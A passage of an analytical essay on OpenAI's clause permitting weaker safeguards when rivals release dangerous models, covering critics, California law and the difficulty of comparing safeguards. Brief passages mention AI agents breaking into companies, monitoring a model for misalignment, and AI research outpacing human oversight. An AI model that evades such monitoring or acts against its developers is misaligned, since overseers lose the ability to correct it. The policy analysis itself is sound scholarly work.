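The warning no longer appears in the overview of version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September. But Google now considers other companies' models in its ordinary test for releasing a model that people could misuse. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are publicly available with few protections. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps this test.

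| Point | Anthropic's footnote (2024) | OpenAI's clause (2025) | Google's release test (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other developer does | Passes a dangerous threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Makes a similarly capable model publicly available with few protections |
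| Standard of proof | None stated | "Rigorously confirm" | None stated |
| What the company must acknowledge | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own | That it is making the adjustment | Nothing, under the test itself |
| How its protection must compare | Not stated | More protective than the other developer's | Matching the security of comparable models can be enough |
| Further duty | Press the US government to regulate | Share information showing that its safeguards are more protective | None in the test |

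Of the three companies, OpenAI sets the strictest conditions on proof and on keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's, while Anthropic's footnote sets the strictest obligations to the public. Google's test requires the least, but it is closer to OpenAI's ordinary release process under Section 4.2 than to the clause. OpenAI can also use that process, so the argument from candour applies only to changes it makes through the clause.

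A company can also rewrite its policy openly. OpenAI announced its own rewrite in August 2026, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic publicly lists the versions of its policy and publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in most of the recent ones. The clause's advantage over an open rewrite is that OpenAI committed itself beforehand to the conditions for relaxing safeguards.

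### Influence on standards

A careful developer that keeps strict rules while its rivals drop theirs may lose customers and staff, and eventually its place among the leading companies. Governments and other developers would then have less reason to listen to it, and the remaining leading companies would be less careful. On this view, it may be worth giving up one safeguard that no longer achieves much so that the developer can keep its influence.

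There is some evidence that leading developers have this kind of influence. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI released the beta version of its framework within three months of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also believes that the principles in such policies helped inform new laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for AI.

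This is Anthropic's own account, and OpenAI might have written a framework anyway. More importantly, Anthropic says it gained influence by adopting strict rules before others did, which hardly supports loosening them. Anthropic also had less influence than it wanted. It had hoped that evidence from its own models would persuade other companies and governments to act when capabilities reached a threshold, but the evidence was usually too ambiguous.

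A leading developer may also be the first to meet a new danger and can then warn others, which a developer two years behind could not do. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a warning of this kind in August 2026, when he spoke of the need to prepare "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He was discussing the company's new security measures, not the clause.

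OpenAI doesn't make this argument in Section 4.3, and the conditions there don't reflect it. The company could relax its safeguards in response to a much smaller developer's release, even if it were comfortably in the lead and its influence were not at risk.

### When the reasoning applies

The case holds only if the people whom OpenAI's safeguards stop can and will use the rival's system instead. How often this is true is partly an empirical question, but in some situations it is false from the outset.

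OpenAI's reasoning is weaker when nobody outside the rival company can use its model. Such a model doesn't help a would-be attacker unless somebody steals it or an insider misuses it. Google counts only publicly available models when it judges the marginal risk of a release, whereas a system still in development can trigger OpenAI's clause. For most misuse, then, OpenAI's reasoning supports a narrower trigger than the one in its clause.

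The assumption also fails for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. If a rival's AI agents break into one company, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another is no less harmful. The share s in the formula is then close to zero, and the safeguard is worth as much as before. The monitoring that adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead for OpenAI seems to be at least partly of this kind, since Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI monitored Astra for signs of misalignment during training and evaluation. A rival's carelessness therefore gives OpenAI little reason to drop this monitoring, even though it is one of the clearest examples of a burdensome safeguard.

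Google's framework is consistent with this distinction. It lists other companies' models among the considerations for releasing a model that people could misuse, but not among those for a model that could greatly speed up AI research or act against its developers' intentions. The lists are only examples, so Google may not have meant much by the omission.

OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as biology and cybersecurity. This makes some sense at the High level, where OpenAI requires only security controls, because a thief who can steal the rival's model has less need of OpenAI's. At the Critical level, OpenAI's main worry is that AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to oversee it. A second unprotected system would add to that risk, even if a rival had built the first.

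## The case against the clause as erosion of safety under competition

Critics start from the same competition and reach the opposite conclusion: they expect carelessness to spread from one company to the next.

### Reception in April 2025

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that experts were divided over Version 2. Several praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily and for defining risks more clearly.

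Of the critics quoted, only Gary Marcus, who has long criticised OpenAI, clearly addressed the clause. He said it was a sign of a coming race to the bottom, in which companies lower their standards in response to one another. In his view, OpenAI was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone", and competitive pressure, not safety, governed its decisions.

Directly after the clause, Goldman and Kahn quote a statement by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and that companies were openly racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the massive risks. The words they quote express a general worry about competition in the industry and don't mention the clause, so the connection to Section 4.3 is Fortune's.

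Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was criticising OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use), not for the clause. He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

Press accounts of the clause differed in how they presented its conditions. Goldman and Kahn quoted the sentence from OpenAI's announcement about adjusting its requirements, but not the next one, which lists the conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* included a condition but made it stricter, requiring that overall risk not increase, whereas OpenAI rules out only a "meaningful" increase.

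The Decoder also mentioned recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". These reports probably made some readers more suspicious of the clause, but they concern how long OpenAI tests its own models and are not evidence of how it would respond to a rival's release.

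### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave OpenAI a C+ for its safety framework. The institute grades AI companies on safety about twice a year, using a panel of outside experts. One reviewer said OpenAI had rolled back commitments through a framework that "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". The institute also reported that reviewers criticized "all the developers" because "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". It concluded that this attitude encourages a collective race to the bottom.

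As a description of OpenAI's clause, this is too loose, since it leaves out both the High or Critical threshold and the three conditions.

It is hard to tell how much the clause affected OpenAI's grade, because the Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C for its framework and credited it with a more robust approach to risk management. That edition covered evidence up to 24 June 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI published the clause. The grade later rose slightly although OpenAI had not changed the framework, but the panel had partly changed, so the rise is weak evidence about the clause's effect. The institute's main recommendations to OpenAI in 2026 don't include removing the clause.

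The 2026 edition also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some citing competitors' conduct. The institute wrote in its summary that reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the body of the report that phrase comes from one reviewer, who was talking about Anthropic.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. He said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". He didn't name OpenAI, and the clause's risk condition, as written, rules out such releases.

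Tegmark chairs the institute that publishes the ratings, so they are not entirely independent of his criticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The panel is not a random sample of expert opinion, though that doesn't make the reviewers' arguments wrong.

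### The least careful developer sets the standard

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accept that measuring marginal risk is often sensible, but object to measuring it against competitors. They argue that this "enables the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline", because when one developer drops a safeguard, others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

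They count at least six companies whose frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. One of these companies can unintentionally lower the standard for the others. Meta, for example, considers the benefits of releasing a model as well as the risks, unless the model passes its critical threshold, so it may be more willing to release one with few protections. Other companies could then cite Meta's release as a reason to weaken their own safeguards, even if they would never have accepted Meta's view of the benefits.

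OpenAI's best answer is the protectiveness condition. Suppose we could score a developer's protection from 0 to 100. OpenAI scores 80, another careful developer scores 70, and a rival releases a dangerous model with a score of 20. Under the clause, OpenAI would have to stay above 20, and so would the other careful developer if it adopted the same rule. The lowest score in the industry would remain 20, because neither could respond to the rival by scoring below it.

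This condition is useful because it prevents a race below the rival's level, but developers could still drop almost to that level. If both careful developers went down to 21, the average of the three would fall from about 57 to about 21.

Some rivals might set a very low minimum. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for safety frameworks in 2026 because neither had published one. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalizes open-source developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. The grade doesn't measure how well a particular model is protected, and a company with an F might not have a High system.

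The protectiveness condition does not answer the objection, but the risk condition might. Under the risk condition, OpenAI must stop before 50 if relaxing its safeguards from 80 to 50 would add a meaningful amount of risk, however badly the rival behaves. Whether this limit answers the objection depends on how well OpenAI assesses the risk.

### OpenAI judges its own case

OpenAI makes every judgment the clause calls for, and it has a commercial interest in all of them because they could let it release a model sooner or run it more cheaply.

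The clause could weaken safety even if everyone at OpenAI applies it honestly. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures or underestimate their competitors', and that competition can strengthen both tendencies. The clause's several conditions add little protection if the same bias affects how OpenAI judges each one.

Such a bias can also defeat the protectiveness condition, even if each developer tries to stay ahead of the other. Suppose two developers both deserve a protection score of 50, but each rates itself 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. The first sees itself at 60 and its competitor at 40, so it could lower its protection until it believed its score was 41, when it was really 31. The second would then rate the first at 21, and could lower its own protection until it believed its score was 22, when it was really 12.

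OpenAI can reply that it already judges its own safeguards in every release, so the clause doesn't introduce a new problem. It also promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Williams and colleagues think that lowering protections could weaken public trust and provoke a backlash against the industry, so OpenAI would have good reason not to announce an adjustment lightly. The protectiveness condition requires OpenAI to "share information to validate this claim", which could let outsiders catch a mistake.

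But "this claim" refers only to the claim that OpenAI's safeguards are more protective than the rival's. The promise doesn't cover the assessment of added risk, which would keep OpenAI's score from falling to 21. The prospect of a backlash could also have the opposite effect, because it gives OpenAI a reason to rely instead on Section 4.2, which requires no announcement.

How OpenAI classifies its models also affects what outsiders can see. In the week it published version 2, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. She wasn't discussing the clause, but her point matters for any safeguard that relies on disclosure.

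The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would take the decision away from the executives who feel the commercial pressure most directly. But the group is also part of OpenAI, and only a judge from outside the company would fully answer this objection. OpenAI's wording does less to address this objection than any other objection to the clause.

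### Commitments that yield when they become costly

A company's promise matters mainly when the company would rather break it, and a competitor's release of a dangerous system without safeguards may well give it a reason to.

Suppose a haulage firm promises that its drivers will rest every four hours unless a competitor's drivers stop resting. As long as every firm's drivers rest, the firm loses little business by keeping the promise, because nobody delivers faster. Then one competitor drops its rest breaks and starts winning customers. Other road users now need the promise more, but its exception allows the firm to drop its rest breaks too.

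Marcus makes a similar argument when he charges that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions. The Future of Life Institute's account also fits, since it describes several companies weakening their pledges to pause as their models became more dangerous. Neither is direct evidence of why OpenAI wrote the clause. Williams and colleagues note that none of the safety frameworks explicitly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for comparing risks with competitors.

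Critics also doubt that strict standards are always a disadvantage. A company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and staff. It may also be better prepared for future regulation and have more influence over it. A good safety record can protect its reputation if something goes wrong. If these benefits are large, OpenAI would lose less than it might fear by keeping its safeguards when a careless rival does not, and would have less need for an exception.

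The haulage example is slightly misleading about how the clause depends on cost. OpenAI could lose many customers to a careful competitor with a better product and gain no right to relax its safeguards, while a small, careless developer could trigger the clause after taking hardly any. The risk condition also requires OpenAI to keep an expensive safeguard if it still prevents a lot of harm. The haulage firm's exception would fail that condition, because each exhausted driver adds danger whatever other firms do. The comparison therefore fits harm from a misbehaving model better than it fits misuse.

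The clause's wording therefore gives this objection less support than it first appears to. The objection rests instead on a prediction about how OpenAI would apply the clause. The company would have to decide whether an added risk was "meaningful" at a time when it might badly want to conclude that it wasn't.

OpenAI has made its restraint conditional in other ways too. In 2026 it and Anthropic each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. No company committed to going first. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra that August, which suggests it will sometimes stop alone, but it did so because of its own model's capabilities and not under pressure from a rival.

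### Responsibility for one's own contribution

The remaining objection is moral. A competitor's recklessness may explain why a company's precautions achieve less, but it doesn't obviously excuse the company for dropping them.

Williams and colleagues warn AI companies about their legal risk with the example of a worker who works at five asbestos mines over his career. None of the mines protects him, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that his precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway. If that were a good excuse, nobody would be responsible for the illness. Some courts would instead hold every owner liable.

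The example also shows how a series of reasonable-looking decisions can make harm harder to undo. Suppose all five mines protect their workers at first, and then two stop. A worker who passes through all five will now fall ill whatever the other three do, so on OpenAI's reasoning their precautions no longer help, and they stop too. If the first two later bring back protection, the worker will still fall ill because the other three have stopped.

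Other industries rarely accept this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare risks between systems, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. OpenAI's clause instead uses a developer whose safeguards have fallen short as the comparison. Williams and colleagues do mention a partial precedent in biosecurity research, where people sometimes consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated.

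OpenAI could answer that the clause doesn't use a rival's conduct to excuse harm, because it only allows changes that add little harm. Keeping a safeguard that no longer protects anyone may satisfy the company's conscience, but it may also hinder legitimate users. The asbestos example leaves out this drawback, because masks for miners don't prevent anyone else from doing useful work.

That reply is good if OpenAI's estimate of the added harm is right. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its competitor adds little to it. A mine owner who hands out a few masks is more protective than one who hands out none, but a worker who would get no mask at either mine is no safer.

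Suppose OpenAI drops a check, and someone whom the check would have blocked uses its model to carry out an attack. Suppose also that he would otherwise have carried it out with a rival's model. People who judge an action only by the difference it makes will find little to blame OpenAI for. Others hold a company responsible for harm it helps cause, even if somebody else would have helped instead. Neither a more accurate risk assessment nor an independent judge would remove their objection.

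## The view that the clause changes little, and what the law adds

Another view is that the clause, Section 4.3, makes hardly any difference, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards just as easily without it. Supporters and critics of the clause both assume that it does make a difference.

### What OpenAI could do without the clause

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model rated High for biology without identity checks, and no rival has acted carelessly. If the SAG objects, the chief executive can release it anyway, since OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster" and makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The safeguards must still sufficiently minimize the risk, but the chief executive also makes management's final decision on whether they do.

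OpenAI could drop the checks for all its biology models by amending the framework, which requires no particular reason or waiting period for an amendment. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI called the framework "a living document". The rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026 followed trouble with OpenAI's own models rather than misconduct by a rival.

The clause has stricter requirements than either of these routes, so a company looking for an easy way to relax its safeguards would not choose it. This weakens the critics' case, because OpenAI could already relax its safeguards without the clause, and also the supporters' case, because the clause's conditions leave the easier routes open.

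Supporters can point to the wording, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to a rival "but only if" it meets the three conditions. If the chief executive waived a requirement because of a rival's release and ignored those conditions, he would break the policy, even though he has the authority to make release decisions. The clause therefore restricts OpenAI until the company amends it.

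### A standard too vague to lower

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that the policy restricts the company much. He recommends thinking of OpenAI "as doing whatever leadership wants", and doesn't expect the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee or the board to object successfully. That is a prediction about how people will act, and a reader who trusts the board more could reject it.

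His argument from the text is stronger. Safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but that standard would be right for a model at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how much protection a High model needs. OpenAI also doesn't say how certain it must be that the safeguards work. He concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The clause changes little for misuse safeguards, because a company can only lower a requirement that was reasonably definite to begin with, and few of OpenAI's requirements for these safeguards were.

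Stein-Perlman nevertheless thinks the section on marginal risk is good. He doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but he thinks a promise to say so publicly and share evidence is better than no promise. He also suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are. OpenAI could then cite a permission it had published years earlier rather than confess to a broken promise. But making that admission easier may also make it easier for a company to have weak safeguards.

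### The affordance analysis

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reach a similar conclusion more systematically. They use affordance theory, which comes from ecological psychology and studies what an object lets its users do. Their version grades how strongly an object pushes people towards or away from an action. An object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. At a swimming pool, a sign asking people to shower first is a request, and a turnstile that opens only after they have showered is a demand. People can work around everything on this scale except demands and refusals.

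Applying the method also means identifying for whom this is true and in what circumstances. A person has to notice what the object makes possible, have the skill to use it, and have the standing to do so in their culture or institution.

Coggins and colleagues first compared version 2 of the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT, to see which ones OpenAI singles out for testing. They then assigned one of the verbs to each passage they took about OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They found requests to test for a small minority of the risks and no demands. The only refusal in their tables is the rule on filibustering, which bars any attempt by the SAG to block a decision by leadership.

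They bring in the clause in their last main finding, that the framework "allows" the chief executive to release very dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so". But their wording is inconsistent. In a note on competition, they write that the framework "encourages" greater tolerance of such releases, and in the discussion that it "requests" that OpenAI assess competition with a view to greater tolerance. "Allows" fits the text best, because OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust its safeguards.

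The word "especially" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. If the chief executive can already overrule or bypass the SAG when no rival is involved, a rival's release gives him no new power, and the clause adds conditions he would not otherwise face. Coggins and colleagues quote those conditions but don't examine them individually. Their evidence about leadership's powers therefore gives more support to the view that the clause changes little than to their own remark about competitors.

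The paper finds no demands in the framework partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same could be said of any written policy, however strict, so this doesn't show that the framework is weak. The quoted passages about leadership are better evidence. The paper also says the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but its source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which can't show who was leading it in September 2025.

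Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one company's policy and did not systematically examine how it interacts with regulation. This limit soon mattered, because California's governor signed a law on such policies the same month the paper appeared.

### How somebody could show a breach

Even if nobody can enforce the clause, outsiders can use its written conditions to show whether OpenAI has broken its word. Some conditions are much better suited to this than others.

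A breach of the acknowledgment condition is the easiest to show. It would be obvious if an employee revealed that OpenAI had dropped a requirement because of a rival and had never said so. An outsider would usually have to compare two companies' safeguards to show a breach of the protectiveness condition, though OpenAI would also be in breach if it shared no information at all. The risk condition is the weakest because OpenAI only has to "assess" that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and a careless assessment would satisfy that wording. An outsider would have to show that OpenAI made no such assessment, or that it reached the opposite conclusion and went ahead.

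OpenAI's public standard for audits made it possible to criticize the company for falling short, but OpenAI was free to respond by lowering the standard. In the beta, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored this, an accusation he could make only because the promise was in writing. In version 2, OpenAI instead promised outside evaluation when it thinks a release warrants it, which Stein-Perlman calls "weaker but more honest".

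### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives someone outside the company the power to act. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

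Such a developer must write and publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies protective measures and secures unreleased models against theft. The developer must then comply with the framework, so any promise it includes there becomes a legal duty, even if the same promise would be voluntary elsewhere.

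California's law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it may change its approach. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer could cite a competitor's release of an unprotected model as its reason for lowering its own safeguards. It wouldn't have to stay more protective than the competitor, whereas the clause requires OpenAI to do so. The law is stricter than the clause in requiring a justification, since OpenAI can acknowledge an adjustment without giving reasons for it.

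The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Even for a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the fine alone would not deter a company that badly wanted to release a model, though a public lawsuit might. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a critic who finds a breach must persuade that office to act.

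Employees may tell the attorney general about a breach. The law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report suspected violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. Violations include failure to follow the statutory framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reports from employees help with the conditions that outsiders find hardest to check, since safety staff would probably know whether anyone had assessed the added risk of a change and what they had concluded.

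The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A risk can therefore fall outside the law because the information is in a textbook, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides it. OpenAI's own biology threshold is similar, because it uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. The exclusion doesn't settle how strong a developer's safeguards must be against the risks the law still covers.

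### Which document California enforces

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI designates that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under this California law, and the document does not contain the clause. If this is right, using the clause would neither comply with the statutory framework nor modify it, and breaking the clause's conditions would not in itself be a violation.

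The two documents are linked. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. The governance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework quite well.

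California's attorney general could therefore argue that the two documents together form the statutory framework. OpenAI would answer that it has published a framework, identified it clearly, and kept a separate policy for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument. The law requires a developer to publish "a" framework, and if every additional safety document were enforceable too, companies would have a reason to write fewer of them.

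The rule against misleading statements applies whether or not the clause is part of the statutory framework, because it covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear. If OpenAI used the clause and announced that its safeguards were still more protective than the rival's, while its own tests showed the opposite, the announcement could break the law. OpenAI could also break it by continuing to present the Preparedness Framework as current practice after quietly abandoning part of it. California law may therefore give some legal force to OpenAI's promise to be honest about its safeguards, but none to its promise to keep them strong.

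### Compliance or modification

If the Preparedness Framework did count, or if OpenAI moved the clause into the governance framework, it would matter whether using the clause meant following the framework or changing it. The statute gives little guidance on this because it doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

The answer probably depends on which safeguard OpenAI weakens. Identity checks appear in the Preparedness Framework only as an example of a possible safeguard. OpenAI could drop them under the clause without changing the document, so it would have a good argument that it was complying. But regular outside security audits are on the list of practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models, and if it stopped requiring them, the published list would be wrong. OpenAI could argue that the clause had always permitted this, but the list would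 have changed in substance, and publishing a new version with a justification would be safer.

The clause would be more useful to OpenAI in a legally binding policy than in a voluntary one. A company that abandons a safeguard required by a voluntary policy risks embarrassment, but if the policy is binding, the company risks a penalty unless it changes the policy openly or the policy already contains an exception. The argument that the clause changes little relies on OpenAI's freedom to ignore or rewrite its own rules, so it gets weaker as the legal penalties for ignoring them increase.

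### What the governance framework allows

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no provision like Section 4.3. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless OpenAI adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", with no exception for a competitor's conduct. The Preparedness Framework has a similar rule about minimizing risk, and it is unclear whether the clause can override it. But the clause doesn't modify the governance framework's rule, which OpenAI must also satisfy for the models that framework covers.

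Much still depends on what level of risk OpenAI considers acceptable. It takes account of the scale and probability of harm and leaves a safety margin, but gives no figure. Its risk assessments also draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models," so a rival's model could affect its judgment, much as it can under Section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework.

The governance framework also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In describing how it follows the code, OpenAI doesn't mention any permission to lower safeguards because of rivals, or any rule specifically against it. It mentions an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer", but this concerns when OpenAI must update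 its report on a model, not how well it must protect the model.

Two procedures OpenAI describes would make it harder to leave a relaxation in place without reviewing it. First, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. An adjustment under the clause has no expiry date, but if the reasoning relied on a rival's unprotected model, the rival's withdrawal of that model would be an obvious condition to list. Second, for models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report if something materially undermines the basis for accepting it, which removing an important safeguard could well do.

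The practical effect is greatest for security. OpenAI's listed protections for unreleased models include encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as approval by more than one person. Suppose a rival trained a High model on poorly protected servers, and OpenAI used the clause to stop requiring that second approval. The Preparedness Framework might permit this, but the governance framework would then describe a control that OpenAI no longer used, so OpenAI would have to keep the control or amend the document. A material amendment would have to go before the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI would have to publish its justification within 30 days.

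Identity checks for biology users are not on any list in the governance framework, so OpenAI could drop them without amending the framework if it still judged the remaining risk acceptable.

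## Whether OpenAI can confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI can use the clause only if it can "rigorously confirm" what another developer has done. It would have to establish that the rival's system has High or Critical capability and that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Under the April 2025 announcement, though not under Section 4.3, it would also have to confirm that baseline risk has risen as a result. Even without that requirement, OpenAI would need to know what people can already do with the rival's model to tell how much risk its own change adds.

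### What evidence each finding needs

OpenAI tests its own models using versions that almost never refuse, but it usually can't get such a version of a rival's model. A rival's model may therefore score poorly only because it refuses to answer. A good score is more informative, because a model that does well despite its refusals must have the knowledge being tested.

Test scores are also only a rough guide to whether a model meets the High threshold in biology, which concerns how much the model helps a novice make a weapon. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organisation, complains that developers' methods and results are often so opaque that outsiders can't know what the tests measure. The tests also arguably miss the physical obstacles to making a weapon, which sceptics consider the main ones. Epoch AI is unsure how strong the sceptics'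 case is and thinks settling the question would probably take studies of people doing the physical work. OpenAI could run such a study on a rival's public model, but it would take far longer than an automated test.

To compare safeguards, OpenAI needs to know how often people can trick the rival's model into answering harmful requests, what share of misusers the rival catches and how quickly, and who it refuses to serve. It also needs to know how well the rival protects the model from theft.

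How much a rival's release raises baseline risk depends on what was already available. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the safety policy of Elon Musk's AI company, argues that a developer only has to stop its model from adding to the help people can already get from open-weight, weakly guarded and stolen models. By the same reasoning, if a dangerous model is already free to download, a rival's release with equally poor safeguards may hardly change the baseline.

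### Open, closed and unreleased systems

How much of this evidence OpenAI can get depends mainly on how the rival makes its system available.

| Rival's system | Capability | Safeguards | Effect on baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | OpenAI can run its full tests and retrain the model to stop refusing | Users can remove refusals, and the developer can't monitor private copies | Hard to measure, because nobody can see who uses private copies |
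| Closed | OpenAI can test through an ordinary account, but refusals may lower the score | OpenAI can test refusals and filters, but not monitoring, most account checks or security | The rival may have usage records, but OpenAI doesn't |
| Unreleased | OpenAI depends on the rival's statements, leaks or incidents | Almost nothing is visible from outside | Probably small for misuse, unless someone steals the model or an insider misuses it |

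OpenAI could test a rival's monitoring of a closed model by posing as a misuser. If the rival bans the account, it evidently does some monitoring, though one ban doesn't show how many misusers it misses. If the account stays open, the rival may have noticed nothing, or it may be watching the user or preparing a police report. OpenAI could also see what information a new customer has to provide, but not how carefully the rival checks it.

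OpenAI would find it even harder to assess a rival's unreleased model. In August 2026 it was unsure whether its own model, Astra, was Critical, even with full access to it. An outsider could hardly do better with a rival's model. The main exception would be a stolen model that appeared online. OpenAI could test it, and the theft would be good evidence that the rival's security had failed. The clause covers development in theory, but without such a theft OpenAI would seldom have enough evidence to use it before a release.

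### Why safeguards resist ranking

Even complete information might not show which of two developers is more protective. Suppose Developer A relies on refusals, which stop 90 per cent of novices but only 20 per cent of skilled attackers, and its monitoring catches 10 per cent of the rest. Developer B's model rarely refuses, but B checks customers' identities, which turns away 50 per cent of novices and 10 per cent of skilled attackers, and its monitoring catches 60 per cent of those who get in. Overall, A stops more novices, but B stops more skilled attackers.

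Dangerous help therefore reaches 9 per cent of novices at A and 20 per cent at B, but 72 per cent of skilled attackers at A and 36 per cent at B. If 90 novices and 10 skilled attackers try each model, about 15 get dangerous help at A and 22 at B, so A looks safer. With 50 of each, about 40 get it at A and 28 at B. B looks safer once skilled attackers make up more than about 23 per cent of those trying.

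Which system is safer also depends on how much harm each attacker does. If a skilled attacker does ten times as much harm as a novice, B is safer even when only 10 in 100 attackers are skilled. OpenAI doesn't know the real mix of attackers, and it could in good faith choose assumptions that favour its own safeguards. The figures also exclude theft, since a thief who runs a stolen copy avoids all the refusals, checks and monitoring.

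OpenAI doesn't need to decide how to weight different safeguards if a rival's are weaker in every respect. The clause is therefore much easier to apply to a developer with hardly any safeguards than to one whose safeguards differ from OpenAI's.

### Grok 4

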